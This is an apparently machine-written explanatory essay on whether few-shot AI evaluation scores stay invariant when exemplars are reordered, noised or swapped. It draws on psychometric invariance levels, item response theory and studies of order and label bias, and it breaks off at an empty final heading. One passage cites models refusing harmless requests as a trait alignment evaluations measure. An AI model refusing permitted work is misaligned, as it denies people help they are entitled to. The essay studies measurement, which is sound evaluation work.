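# Measurement invariance of few-shot AI evaluations when the exemplars change

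## What a few-shot evaluation measures and what invariance asks

A few-shot evaluation tests a language model (an AI system that continues a text piece by piece) with a few worked questions and answers placed before each test question. These exemplars, which many papers call demonstrations, show the model what kind of task it faces and what an answer should look like. Developers and outside testers use few-shot evaluations to estimate what a model knows, whether it could help someone do serious harm, and how it tends to behave.

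Measurement invariance is a concept from psychometrics, the statistical study of tests of ability and personality. A test is invariant if it measures the same thing in the same way when the conditions of testing change. In a few-shot evaluation, the exemplars are one of those conditions, and the evaluator chooses them, often from many others that would have served as well.

The usual vocabulary comes from the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It distinguishes three conditions by the number of exemplars in the prompt, which is the text the model receives. Few-shot means as many exemplars as fit, at that time typically 10 to 100. One-shot means a single exemplar, and zero-shot means none, only an instruction in ordinary language. The model's weights, the internal numbers learned in training, stay the same in all three conditions, so exemplars affect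 the answers only by being in the prompt.

### From prompt to score

A harmless multiple-choice question is enough to show all the parts.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Choose the correct answer to each question about general science. |
| Exemplar 1 | Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth. Answer: B |
| Exemplar 2 | What do bees collect from flowers to make honey? (A) Nectar (B) Sap (C) Dew (D) Resin. Answer: A |
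| Exemplar 3 | At what temperature does water boil at sea level? (A) 50 °C (B) 75 °C (C) 100 °C (D) 150 °C. Answer: C |
| Test question | Which gas do green plants take in for photosynthesis? (A) Oxygen (B) Nitrogen (C) Helium (D) Carbon dioxide. Answer: |
| Model output | D, carbon dioxide |
| Extracted answer | D |
| Score | 1 |

The evaluator joins the first five rows into one text and sends it to the model. The text ends with the word "Answer", so the natural continuation is a letter. A program then finds the letter in the output, compares it with the answer key, and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Some evaluators instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the four letters, which can give a different score.

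For each new test question, the evaluator keeps the instruction and the exemplars and replaces only the last part of the prompt. Every question therefore follows the same few exemplars, so any peculiarity in them can affect the whole test.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 15,908 multiple-choice questions, of which 14,079 form the test set. MMLU reserves five questions per subject for few-shot use. An evaluator who puts those five before every question in that subject, in their original order, uses only one exemplar set (one choice of exemplars in one order), although the five questions can be arranged in 120 orders.

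### Items, traits and scores

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) describes the output of any AI evaluation as a table with a row for each system, a column for each item (a test question), and the result in each cell. The average of a row is the accuracy that leaderboards report. One of the paper's tables, for a harder successor of MMLU, has 48 models and 12,257 questions.

Hardly anyone cares about those 12,257 questions for their own sake. Readers take the accuracy as a sign of something more general that nobody can observe directly, such as knowledge of biology. Psychometricians call this a latent trait. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, links it to the cells of the table:

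P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's trait value, β is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. When θ equals β, the chance of success is one half. With a = 1, a model at θ = 1 has a 73% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0.

The formula has no term for the exemplars, so using it on few-shot data means assuming that they make no difference or always make the same difference. Suppose that under another exemplar set the same item behaves as if its difficulty were 0.5. The same model now has a 62% chance of answering correctly, although the model has not changed. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) presents a way to model this kind of change for AI systems that grade texts. It gives each version of the grading prompt (the original, one with a typo,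 one with an extra line break, a paraphrase) its own difficulty and discrimination values, while all versions share one value for the quality of each text. An analyst can treat exemplar sets the same way, keeping the model's trait value the same across sets.

The trait being measured depends on the purpose of the test. Capability evaluations estimate what a model can do, such as solve chemistry problems. Alignment evaluations estimate what it tends to do when it has several options, such as whether it repeats popular falsehoods, favours one group over another, or refuses harmless requests. In a capability evaluation, exemplars can help by showing the answer format, because a model that has the knowledge but answers in the wrong format would otherwise get a zero. In an alignment evaluation, an exemplar that contains a refusal demonstrates the behaviour being tested, so a model that refuses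 afterwards may only be continuing the pattern. Other parts of the prompt can also influence the answers. When Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models, the task instruction and the symbols for the answer options shifted most models' answers more than paraphrasing the questions did.

### Three ways to change the exemplars

Reordering changes only the sequence of the exemplars. Noising adds typos, a wrong answer (Mars as the planet closest to the Sun) or, if the exemplars include worked steps, a mistake in the reasoning. Swapping replaces the exemplars with others.

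A change is an admissible perturbation if it preserves both the task and the correct answers. The evaluator needs to explain any score shift that such a change causes. Only these shifts can count against the test, because a different score is unsurprising when the task itself has changed.

Reordering the exemplars seems admissible, since three separate science questions don't depend on their order. Adding typos that leave a question readable also seems admissible, as does swapping one set of exemplars for another from the same subject, in the same format and at a similar level.

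Wrong answers in the exemplars can change the task, because exemplars help to specify it. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) treats this as one of their main uses, especially where a task needs an unusual format or is hard to describe in words. Three exemplars with wrong answers may specify the task of answering wrongly, and a model that then gives a wrong answer has arguably done what the prompt showed. If only one of the three is wrong, the case is less clear, because a competent reader would probably take it for a mistake. Exemplars with faulty reasoning but right answers don't change which answers count as correct, but they demonstrate a bad method. An evaluator can still use such prompts to learn how easily a model is misled. But before treating a lower score as a measurement defect, the evaluator has to argue that the altered exemplars still specify the same task.

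Even reordering the exemplars could affect the result. According to *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, a model processes the exemplars as a whole and may not treat them as parallel and independent, unlike the examples used in training. In the table's prompt, the exemplar answers run B, A, C. Moving the bee question to the front changes the order to A, B, C, so a model could reach the correct answer, D, by continuing the sequence.

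Swapping the exemplars for a new set is even harder to justify as an admissible change, because the new set can differ in topic, length, difficulty and unstated conventions, such as whether "none of the above" is ever correct. The justification is strongest when the evaluator draws both sets from the same pool using the same rule.

### Meredith's definition

The standard definition of measurement invariance arose from comparisons between groups of people. William Meredith, a psychologist at Berkeley, had analysed 12 cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. His statistical model fitted well only when he allowed the sexes to differ on individual tests in ways that the shared abilities did not account for. If so, what does a difference in scores between the groups mean? Meredith (1993), in *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance*, set out the condition that a test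 must satisfy, and credited it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w) for all x, w and v that can occur

X stands for the responses, W for the latent trait, V for the group or condition, and F for the probability distribution. In words, the distribution of responses given the trait does not depend on the condition. To someone who already knows a test-taker's trait value, the condition adds no information about the responses. The requirement covers the whole distribution, so equal averages do not satisfy it by themselves. (Psychometricians also work with graded levels of invariance, from configural to strict, which support different claims.)

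*Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability* gives an example of a violation of invariance. A boy and a girl are equally good at mathematics, but the girl reads better, so she is more likely to solve a problem set out in a long text. The item therefore favours girls among pupils of equal mathematical ability. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning, or DIF.

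Meredith had attributes such as sex, age and ethnicity in mind for V, but he wrote that its precise nature is immaterial. In *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014) applied the definition to changing conditions within one person. In their application, a questionnaire on agreeableness is biased if the answers shift with mood while agreeableness stays the same. *Measurement invariance across chronic conditions* states explicitly that invariance rules out systematic influence from the context of assessment. An exemplar set is such a context, and V can stand for it without changing the formula.

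Applications of measurement invariance to language models have so far mostly compared things other than exemplar sets. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use Meredith's definition to ask whether a personality test means the same for humans and models, and whether a benchmark such as MMLU measures the same thing across models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages* (2026) is about benchmarks in different languages, and its authors knew of no earlier systematic work of that kind on language-model benchmarks.

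Exemplar sets have an advantage over all of these because the evaluator can assign them. Meredith assumed that trait and condition are related, as when two groups of people differ in average ability. A gap between the groups' scores may then reflect a real difference, so the analyst must match people on ability before attributing the gap to the test. When every model takes the test under every exemplar set, each condition contains the same models with the same trait values. Averaging the definition of invariance over those models shows that, if invariance holds, the distribution of scores must be the same for every set. A gap between two sets is therefore evidence against invariance, even without matching, if it is larger than run-to-run noise, the variation that appears when the same prompts run again.

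The average score can stay the same across exemplar sets even when invariance fails, because one set may help half the models as much as it hurts the other half. Invariance under one kind of change also doesn't guarantee invariance under another. Meredith noted that a test can be invariant between the sexes but fail to be invariant once the analyst also divides them by age. Similarly, a score that is stable when the exemplars are reordered may still depend on which exemplars the evaluator picked.

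### Repeatable and still not invariant

Invariance differs from the more familiar requirements of reliability and validity. Reliability is consistency. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. Validity is whether the score reflects the intended trait. Their example of an invalid measure is a bathroom scale that shows 70 kg no matter who steps on it.

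In a hypothetical example, two models, P and Q, take a ten-item test. Both answer the same six items correctly and guess on the other four, whose correct answers are C, C, C and B. When guessing, P repeats the answer letter from the last exemplar, while Q always picks C. The evaluator runs the test twice with the exemplars in their original order, which ends on the boiling-point question (answer C), and twice with the planet question (answer B) moved to the end.

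| Model | Original order, first run | Original order, second run | Planet question last, first run | Planet question last, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Q | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Each score is the same on every rerun, so an evaluator who only reran the original prompts would find nothing wrong. Yet two models with equal knowledge tie under one order and differ by two points under the other. The problem may also not show up in the total. If the correct answers to the four unknown items were A, B, C and D, P would get exactly one of them right under either order and score 7 both times, but which one it got right would depend on the order.

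A reliability statistic picks up this kind of effect only if the exemplars vary between repetitions. Classical test theory writes an observed score as a true score plus error, where the true score is the average over repetitions. If the exemplars vary, their effect counts as error, and Truong and Koyejo list rearranged few-shot examples among the threats to reliability. If every repetition uses the same exemplars, their effect becomes part of the true score. Adolf and colleagues describe bias as a replicable difference in item scores that does not come from the trait. Rerunning the evaluation does not remove such a difference, and neither does adding more items after the same exemplars.

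Invariance does not guarantee validity. A model that has memorised the answer key may give the same correct letters whatever the exemplars, and its score will then be invariant but poor evidence of its knowledge of science. Sühr and colleagues call invariance a necessary condition for valid comparisons, so other conditions may also be needed. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, distinguish a latent variable, which the analyst computes from responses, from a construct, such as scientific knowledge, which gets its meaning from a theory. Showing that the latent variable is comparable across conditions does not establish that it represents the construct.

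### The model, or the model with its exemplars

All of this assumes that the trait stays the same when the exemplars change, but the exemplars might alter it. A model could learn something from an exemplar that works through a unit conversion and then use it on the test questions, and the higher score would reflect a real but temporary gain in ability. The GPT-3 paper calls this in-context learning. Across its 42 benchmarks, few-shot performance rose faster with model size than zero-shot performance did, so exemplars evidently do not add the same amount to every model's score.

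If the trait belongs to the model as trained, changing the exemplars cannot affect it, so such a gain comes from the measurement. If it belongs to the model in a given context, the gain may be genuine, but the score then describes the model and exemplars together. The second reading has precedent. Truong and Koyejo note that in tests of AI agents, a row of the results table usually stands for a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, because the scaffold contributes a good deal to the result. Sühr and colleagues regard the proper unit of measurement for language models as an open problem, partly because in-context learning affects the answers so strongly.

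The claim an evaluator wants to make should determine whether a few-shot score is treated as a measure of the model alone or of the model together with its exemplars. A company that ships a product with one fixed prompt can reasonably report how the model performs with that prompt. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill also covers prompts that other people will write, so a score from one exemplar set supports it only if other admissible sets would have led to the same conclusion.

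## The levels of invariance and the claims each one supports

Meredith's condition is all or nothing, and real tests rarely meet it exactly. Psychometricians therefore split the link between a trait and a response into parts, check which parts stay the same when the conditions change, and make only the claims that those parts support. For example, an evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is better can tolerate changes that would undermine a claim that one of them scores above 70%.

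### The factor model

For items graded on a scale, such as an answer that can earn up to ten points, the usual tool is the factor model. Sühr and colleagues apply it to language models in this form:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the score on one item and ξ is the latent trait. The intercept α is the average score of models whose trait value is 0. The loading λ is how many points the average score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The error ε covers everything else that affects the answer, and it averages to zero. Each item has its own intercept, loading and error variance. On an item with an intercept of 4 and a loading of 2, a model with a trait value of 1 scores 6 on average.

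Each level of invariance requires one more quantity to be equal across conditions. The right-hand column shows how a new exemplar set could violate that equality on this item.

| Level | What must be equal | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which trait | The new exemplars are very long, and the item starts to depend on how well a model copes with long prompts |
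| Metric | Also the loadings | The loading drops from 2 to 1, so a lead of one trait unit is worth one point instead of two |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The intercept drops from 4 to 3, so every model loses a point |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The averages stay the same, but scores scatter more widely around them |

Partial invariance means that some items meet a level while the others have their own loadings or intercepts in each condition.

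Language models can fail even at the configural level. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes personality questionnaires that lost their intended structure when models answered them. The items grouped mainly by whether agreement raised or lowered the score, rather than by the trait they were meant to measure. An average over such items has no clear meaning, so there is little point in asking whether it is comparable across conditions.

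The higher levels permit more comparisons. According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (2015), which analysed the European Social Survey, metric invariance means that a one-unit rise in the trait has the same meaning in every group, and analysts can compare regression coefficients. Lin adds that comparing averages requires scalar invariance as well as configural and metric invariance. Strict invariance also makes the scores equally precise. If the errors are normally distributed, strict invariance fully satisfies Meredith's condition, because the trait value then determines the whole distribution of responses in every condition.

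### Testing the levels on people

Analysts usually test the levels in order. They first fit a model in which the groups share only the pattern of which items measure which traits. Then they constrain the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts, and sometimes the error variances. Each restriction can worsen the model's fit to the data. If the fit gets only slightly worse, they accept the level and test the next one.

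The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model's fit with that of a baseline in which the items are unrelated, and its best value is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's degrees of freedom, and its best value is 0. A chi-square test can show whether the fit has worsened significantly, but *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) points out that it can flag trivial differences in large samples. Many analysts therefore use the cut-offs that Chen proposed in 2007, under which a step fails if it changes the CFI by more than .01 or the RMSEA by more than .015.

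In *Building Resilience to Misinformation*, Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied these steps to a new media-literacy scale. The 501 participants in the United States and 498 in Singapore rated themselves on 18 items about their knowledge and skills with digital media and with news. A factor model with four related traits fitted acceptably in both countries when only the factor pattern was shared, with a CFI of .955 in the United States and .976 in Singapore. Requiring equal loadings and then equal intercepts changed the fit little, so Qian and colleagues concluded that the scale had scalar invariance. They did not report a test of the strict level.

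*Creativity as a Means to Well-Being in Times of COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) compared three countries using the same cut-offs and had a different result.

| Comparison | Restriction added | Change in CFI | Change in RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Singapore | Equal loadings | .003 | .001 |
| United States and Singapore | Equal intercepts | .008 | .004 |
| Three countries | Equal loadings | .005 | .001 |
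| Three countries | Equal intercepts | .041 | .010 |

In the three-country study, requiring equal intercepts across countries worsened the CFI by four times the permitted amount, although the RMSEA stayed within its limit. On at least some items, people with the same trait values evidently gave different average answers in different countries.

When a step fails, analysts often look for the items responsible. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS* (2026) followed the same people for six months. On its scale of negative feelings, the loadings were stable but the intercepts were not. The intercept fell from 2.51 to 2.14 for "scared" and from 2.60 to 2.28 for "distressed". Once these two intercepts could vary over time, the rest of the scale passed, a result called partial scalar invariance. It then also passed the test of equal error variances.

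The Dutch study allowed the CFI to fall by only .005, a stricter limit of the kind often used for small samples. The American and Singaporean data would have failed the intercept step under that limit. The cut-offs are conventions, so "invariant" means that any differences are small by the chosen standard.

### Right-or-wrong items

Many few-shot evaluations score each answer as right or wrong. Psychometricians call the item response formula for such answers, with its trait θ, difficulty β and discrimination a, the two-parameter model. It resembles the factor model more closely when written in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

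log(P / (1 − P)) = aθ − aβ

The discrimination a replaces the loading, and −aβ replaces the intercept. Configural invariance means the same items depend on the same trait under every exemplar set. Metric invariance means each item's discrimination is also the same under every set, and scalar invariance means its difficulty is too.

Right-or-wrong items have no separate error variance to compare, because the chance of success also determines how much the score varies. Noise can still change an item's discrimination, however. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever a hidden quantity λθ + ε exceeds a threshold τ. If the error ε has a logistic distribution with spread s, the two-parameter model follows, with a = λ/s and β = τ/λ. Exemplars that double the noise halve the discrimination a, even if the loading and threshold stay the same. Equal values of a and β already require equal noise relative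 to the loading, so they give right-or-wrong items the same protection that strict invariance gives graded ones.

### Models A and B under new exemplars

Suppose every item on a test has discrimination 1 and difficulty 0. Model A, with a trait value of 1, is correct 73% of the time, and Model B, with a trait value of 0, is correct 50% of the time. A new exemplar set could change these numbers in several ways.

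| Effect of the new exemplars | Model A | Model B | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 50% | 23 |
| Difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| Discrimination falls from 1 to 0.3 | 57% | 50% | 7 |
| A's effective trait falls by 1.2 | 45% | 50% | −5 |

If difficulty rises, metric invariance holds and scalar invariance fails. Both models lose about 12 points. A's lead barely changes in points and stays exactly 1 in log-odds. But if a score of 70% triggers a decision, such as a more thorough safety review, A triggers it with the original exemplars but not with the new ones.

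If discrimination falls, metric invariance fails. The order is still correct, but the test separates the models much less well. On a test of 100 such items with independent answers, B would almost never beat A under the original exemplars, but would do so by chance about 13% of the time under the new ones. An evaluator might conclude that the models hardly differ, although their traits are as far apart as before.

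When two models take the same items with the same exemplars, changes in difficulty or discrimination cannot reverse their expected order as long as every discrimination stays positive. The model with the higher trait value is more likely to answer each item correctly, so its expected total is higher.

The reversal in the last row of the table therefore comes from a fall in A's effective trait, the trait value at which A performs with the new exemplars in its prompt. This could happen if, for example, A tends to imitate an irrelevant pattern in the exemplars while B ignores it. A faulty item can't explain the reversal, because a change in the item affects both models. If the items had become 1.2 harder, A would indeed score 45%, but B would score only 23%.

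A's trait has changed relative to B's, and removing or repairing items would not fix that. An invariance test may miss the change. If the analyst estimates new trait values for each exemplar set, every item keeps its discrimination and difficulty, and the test can pass at every level even when A and B swap ranks. To find the reversal, the evaluator has to compare each model's estimated trait across the sets.

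Lower discrimination also produces a model-by-exemplar interaction, because it changes A's score more than B's. But two models with equal traits still get equal scores when discrimination falls, whereas their scores differ if one model's effective trait changes.

### Harder items or weaker models

A rise in difficulty has a second possible explanation. In the two-parameter model only the difference between trait and difficulty matters, and

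θ − (β + 0.5) = (θ − 0.5) − β

If every item becomes 0.5 harder, the expected scores are the same as if the items had not changed and every model's trait level had dropped by 0.5. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Testing more models or adding more items of the same kind doesn't solve it, because both explanations imply the same probability for every answer.

Anchor items, which the evaluator has independent reason to think the new exemplars don't affect, can show whether a score change comes from the models' effective traits or from the items. Suppose that models tend to copy the answer letter of the last exemplar when they guess, and that reordering changes this letter from C to B. Questions whose correct answer is A or D should then be exactly as hard as before. If models do worse on these questions too, their effective traits have probably fallen. If scores change only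 on questions whose answer is B or C, the items have changed.

The choice of anchors determines whether a change is attributed to the models or to the items. Suppose 20 items on a 40-item test appear to have become 0.5 harder and the other 20 appear unchanged. If the unchanged items are the anchors, the models are as able as before and half the test has become harder. If the other 20 are the anchors, every model's trait level has fallen by 0.5 and the seemingly unchanged items have become easier. The data fit both accounts, and every account in between, equally well. Statistical tests can show which items behave differently relative to the others, but the evaluator must have a separate reason for treating some of them as fixed.

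The evaluator can also settle the matter by defining the trait as a property of the model as trained, so that any common fall in scores is attributed to the items. This doesn't work if the trait is defined as a property of the model together with its exemplars.

Even the reversal between A and B is only partly identified. The scores show that A fell by 1.2 relative to B. They would be the same if the items had become 0.6 harder, A had lost 0.6 and B had gained 0.6. Without anchors, an evaluator can report the reversal but can't say which model the exemplars affected.

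### People in one group, models in every condition

Each person in the media-literacy study lived in either the United States or Singapore, so nobody could observe how the same person, with the same knowledge, would have answered as a resident of the other country. Comparing the two national averages therefore means comparing scores from different conditions, which requires scalar invariance. Panel studies like the Dutch one test the same people several times, but people's feelings can really change from one month to the next.

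A language model, by contrast, can take the whole test under every exemplar set, and it carries nothing over from the previous round if every prompt starts afresh. Evaluators can also compare all the models under one set, and the resulting ranking doesn't require difficulties or discriminations to be equal across sets.

Evaluators lose this advantage when they take scores from different sources. Suppose model C has a trait value of 0.7, so it scores 67% under the original exemplars. Compared with A's 62% under the harder set, C seems better, although A's trait value is higher. Comparing results that two developers obtained with their own exemplars carries this risk, as does comparing two countries.

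A disadvantage of studying models is that the studies often include few subjects. Sühr and colleagues counted more than 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, but evaluations often cover a few dozen or fewer. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) warn in *GYROval* that with panels of 11 to 20 models, a significance test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% may have a real rate of 8% to 12%. Panels of that size are too small for factor analyses like the one with 999 people, so evaluators have to rely more on direct comparisons of the same model across sets and on simpler statistical models of the items.

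### Ranking, thresholds and trends

The level of invariance a claim needs depends on whether all the models were tested with the same exemplars. The table is for evaluators who want the claim to hold beyond the particular exemplars used. For right-or-wrong items, "scalar" means equal difficulty and equal discrimination.

| Claim | All models took the same set | Models took different sets |
|---|---|---|
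| Model A is better than model B | Configural, with no trait changes large enough to reverse the order | Scalar, with stable traits |
| A is ahead of B by a certain distance on the trait scale | Metric, with stable traits | Scalar, with stable traits |
| A scores above 70% | Scalar, with stable traits | Scalar, with stable traits |
| A new version is better than the old one | Configural, with no trait changes large enough to reverse the order | Scalar, with stable traits |
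| Ability rises by a certain amount per year | Metric, with stable traits | Scalar, with stable traits |

Partial invariance can support the same claims if the evaluator estimates the traits with a model that gives the affected items their own parameters. It does not make the percentage of correct answers comparable across exemplar sets, because that percentage still includes the affected items. If five of 50 questions become much harder under a new exemplar set, every model's percentage falls, even if the other 45 are unaffected.

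Threshold claims are the most demanding because they compare a model's score with a fixed line instead of another model's score. When all the items become harder, A and B both lose points and keep their order, but the 70% line doesn't move, so A can fall below it. The result in the example doesn't depend on the exact figure, since any line between 62% and 73% would give A different verdicts under the two sets.

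Changing the exemplars between test dates can distort trends. If an evaluator tests A with the harder set one year and the original set the next, A's score rises 11 points, from 62% to 73%, even though the model hasn't changed. Retesting the old model with the new exemplars removes this error. Exemplars with low discrimination can cause the opposite error by making progress appear much slower. If successive models have trait values of 0 and 1, the score rises 23 points with the original exemplars but only 7 with exemplars whose discrimination is 0.3.

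Lin makes a similar distinction in less detail. According to Lin, invariance doesn't apply to a study of a single model because there are no groups to compare. A comparison of several models, model versions or systematically varied prompts may need invariance before anyone can interpret a score difference as a difference in the trait. The exemption for single models seems too broad for threshold claims, since readers usually assume these hold for other prompts too.

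There is some evidence that rankings hold when scores change substantially. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models two-option scenarios about cultural values, in which neither option is correct. They varied the topic and the role the model had to play, and for 11 of the models also the language and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the rank order of the models stayed the same. This resembles the effect of higher difficulty in the example. However, the study did not vary exemplars. A new topic also changes the content of the test, so it is less clearly an admissible perturbation than a new order of exemplars.

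A less reassuring result comes from a study by Trhlik and colleagues, cited by Didenko and colleagues, of nine models in five deployment contexts. It measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. The average was 0.66, and values for individual traits ranged from 0.36 to 0.90. The broad order of the models was fairly stable, but their finer positions shifted. An evaluator therefore has to check whether rankings are stable for the models and exemplars in question.

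### Is invariance required at all?

Researchers who compare countries have argued for years about how much invariance a comparison needs. Bratt quotes a 2023 review in which Leitgöb and colleagues write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". Many methodologists hold that group averages are not comparable without it. But surveys covering many countries often fail the scalar test, so applying this rule strictly would make a great deal of expensive data unusable for comparing averages.

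Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues argue in *Non-invariance?* (2023) that a failed test does not show that people understand the questions differently. They argue that a main source of failure is that scales have fixed end points. When a country's average is close to the top of the scale, most people give similar answers. This small variation lowers the correlations between items and the loadings, even if everyone understands the questions in the same way.

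Benchmark scores have end points too. On items with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0, models with trait values of 0 and 1 score 50% and 73%, a difference of 23 points, but models with values of 3 and 4 score 95% and 98%, a difference of only 3. If good exemplars raised the effective traits of a whole group of models by 3, a factor model fitted to the raw scores would have much lower loadings, and metric invariance would appear to fail even though no item's discrimination or difficulty had changed.

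Meuleman and colleagues replied in *Why measurement invariance is important in comparative research* (2023) that the argument about end points overlooks factor models suited to ordered categories. The reply is convincing for right-or-wrong items because the two-parameter model accounts for the flattening near 0% and 100%, so it can describe all four of these models with one discrimination and one difficulty. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered in *Against the Mainstream* that the standard diagnostics remain inconclusive when group averages differ widely. For an evaluator, the practical lesson is to avoid using a linear factor model on scores close to the ends of the scale. Items that nearly every AI model gets right provide little information even when the statistical model is suitable.

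The two sides also disagree about what should replace the test. Welzel and colleagues would judge a measure by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts. Meuleman and colleagues object that such checks already assume comparable measurement. The same circularity can arise with models. A strong correlation between a few-shot chemistry score and a score on a second chemistry benchmark is some evidence of validity, but if both benchmarks used the same style of exemplars, some of the correlation may come from the models' reactions to that style.

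Bratt reports that critics also object to the factor model itself because they think some scores are better understood as indexes. The items in an index define the quantity and don't have to reflect one underlying trait. For example, a survey can add up how much beer, wine and spirits people drink even if the three amounts are uncorrelated. Similarly, a benchmark average could simply stand for performance on its mixture of questions, which in MMLU includes 303 on chemistry and 1,763 on law, according to Sühr and colleagues. Such an index doesn't need equal loadings or even a single trait. But it would still change if the exemplars made the law questions harder, so the evaluator would still have to show that the result doesn't depend on one exemplar set.

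Bratt tested how much the failures matter in practice, with data on trust from 546,954 respondents to the European Social Survey in 39 countries. By Chen's cut-offs, the data gave some support for metric invariance across countries and none for scalar invariance. Bratt then compared simple country averages with scores from a statistical method that adjusts for differences between countries in individual items. Within each survey round, the two sets of scores correlated at .994 or higher for social trust and .983 or higher for political trust. The simple averages would have shown which countries have more trust almost as well as the adjusted scores.

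This is good evidence against a blanket ban on comparisons without scalar invariance, but it gives less support to threshold claims. Bratt notes that a correlation of .98 can coexist with a large discrepancy for one or two countries. An evaluator who ranks 39 models might accept one such error, but the same error might change a decision about a single model. The simple averages also looked more precise than they were. In the latest round, the confidence intervals of different countries overlapped in 10.1% of cases for adjusted political-trust scores but in only 5.5% for simple averages. The comparison also treats the adjusted scores as the standard, which some critics of invariance testing do not accept.

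Passing the test does not guarantee equivalent measurement either, as Bratt concluded from a survey round conducted during the pandemic. Nine of the 31 countries in that round switched from interviews to questionnaires that people filled in alone. Bratt expected respondents to report less trust without an interviewer present, and used the switch as a known case of measurements that were not comparable. They can still pass because of the identification problem. If the absence of an interviewer lowers the answers to all the trust questions in proportion to their loadings, the whole change appears in the factor model as lower trust, and every item passes. An exemplar set that makes all the questions harder by the same amount would also pass.

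## Reordering and swapping the exemplars

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews to be labelled positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four exemplars and ran each set in every possible order. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, changing only the order could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 93.4%, close to the best results of the time. The spread stayed large with 16 exemplars and, on some tasks, in bigger versions of the model.

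*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four exemplars on models ranging from GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On film reviews, some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. The largest model averaged 93.9% on this task, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On Subj, where the model decides whether a sentence is subjective or objective, the same model averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. An evaluator who tested only film reviews would therefore have wrongly concluded that increasing model size removes sensitivity to exemplar order.

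### Biases towards certain answers

Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to three biases. Majority label bias favours the answer that occurs most often in the exemplars, and recency bias favours answers that occur near the end of the prompt. When one negative exemplar followed three positive ones, the model called nearly 90% of the reviews negative, so the last exemplar outweighed the other three. Common token bias favours words frequent in the training text. On DBPedia, a set of texts spread evenly over 14 topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Because this bias appears even without exemplars, it explains why the choice of label words matters but not why the order does.

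Copying also occurs on open-ended questions. In a test of factual recall with four exemplars, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the exemplar answers, although an exemplar answer was correct for only 24.7% of the questions.

According to Zhao and colleagues, these biases usually cause a simple shift in the model's output probabilities. With one prompt, the model assigned such high probabilities to "positive" that the normal cut-off of 50% produced many false positives. A cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy, because the probabilities still separated positive reviews from negative ones well.

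A calculation shows how such a shift, measured in log-odds, can bring a capable model close to chance. In this hypothetical test, half the reviews are positive and half are negative, and without bias the model labels 90% of each correctly.

| Shift towards "negative" | Correct on negative reviews | Correct on positive reviews | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 55% | 77% |
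| 4 | almost 100% | 14% | 57% |

Negative reviews become easier and positive ones harder, while the model still distinguishes them equally well. If every model shifted by the same amount, metric invariance would hold and scalar invariance would fail. The effect on the total score also depends on the mix of items, so the same bias would raise the score on a test with mostly negative reviews.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the shift by replacing the test review with a string with no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would give "positive" a probability of 50% for this string, but with one pair of exemplars GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. They divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for the string, and chose the label with the larger result. With two labels, this raises the cut-off for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%, because if p is the probability of "positive", p/0.618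 is larger than (1 − p)/0.382 exactly when p is larger than 0.618. The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and reduced the variation between prompts.

Lu and colleagues also found that most of the failing orders produced very one-sided predictions. Picking orders by measures that penalise one-sided or overconfident predictions improved accuracy by a relative 13%, averaged over 11 tasks. When they applied the "N/A" correction to GPT-2, accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely from order to order, so a shifted cut-off explains only part of the effect of order.

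### Orders that help one model and hurt another

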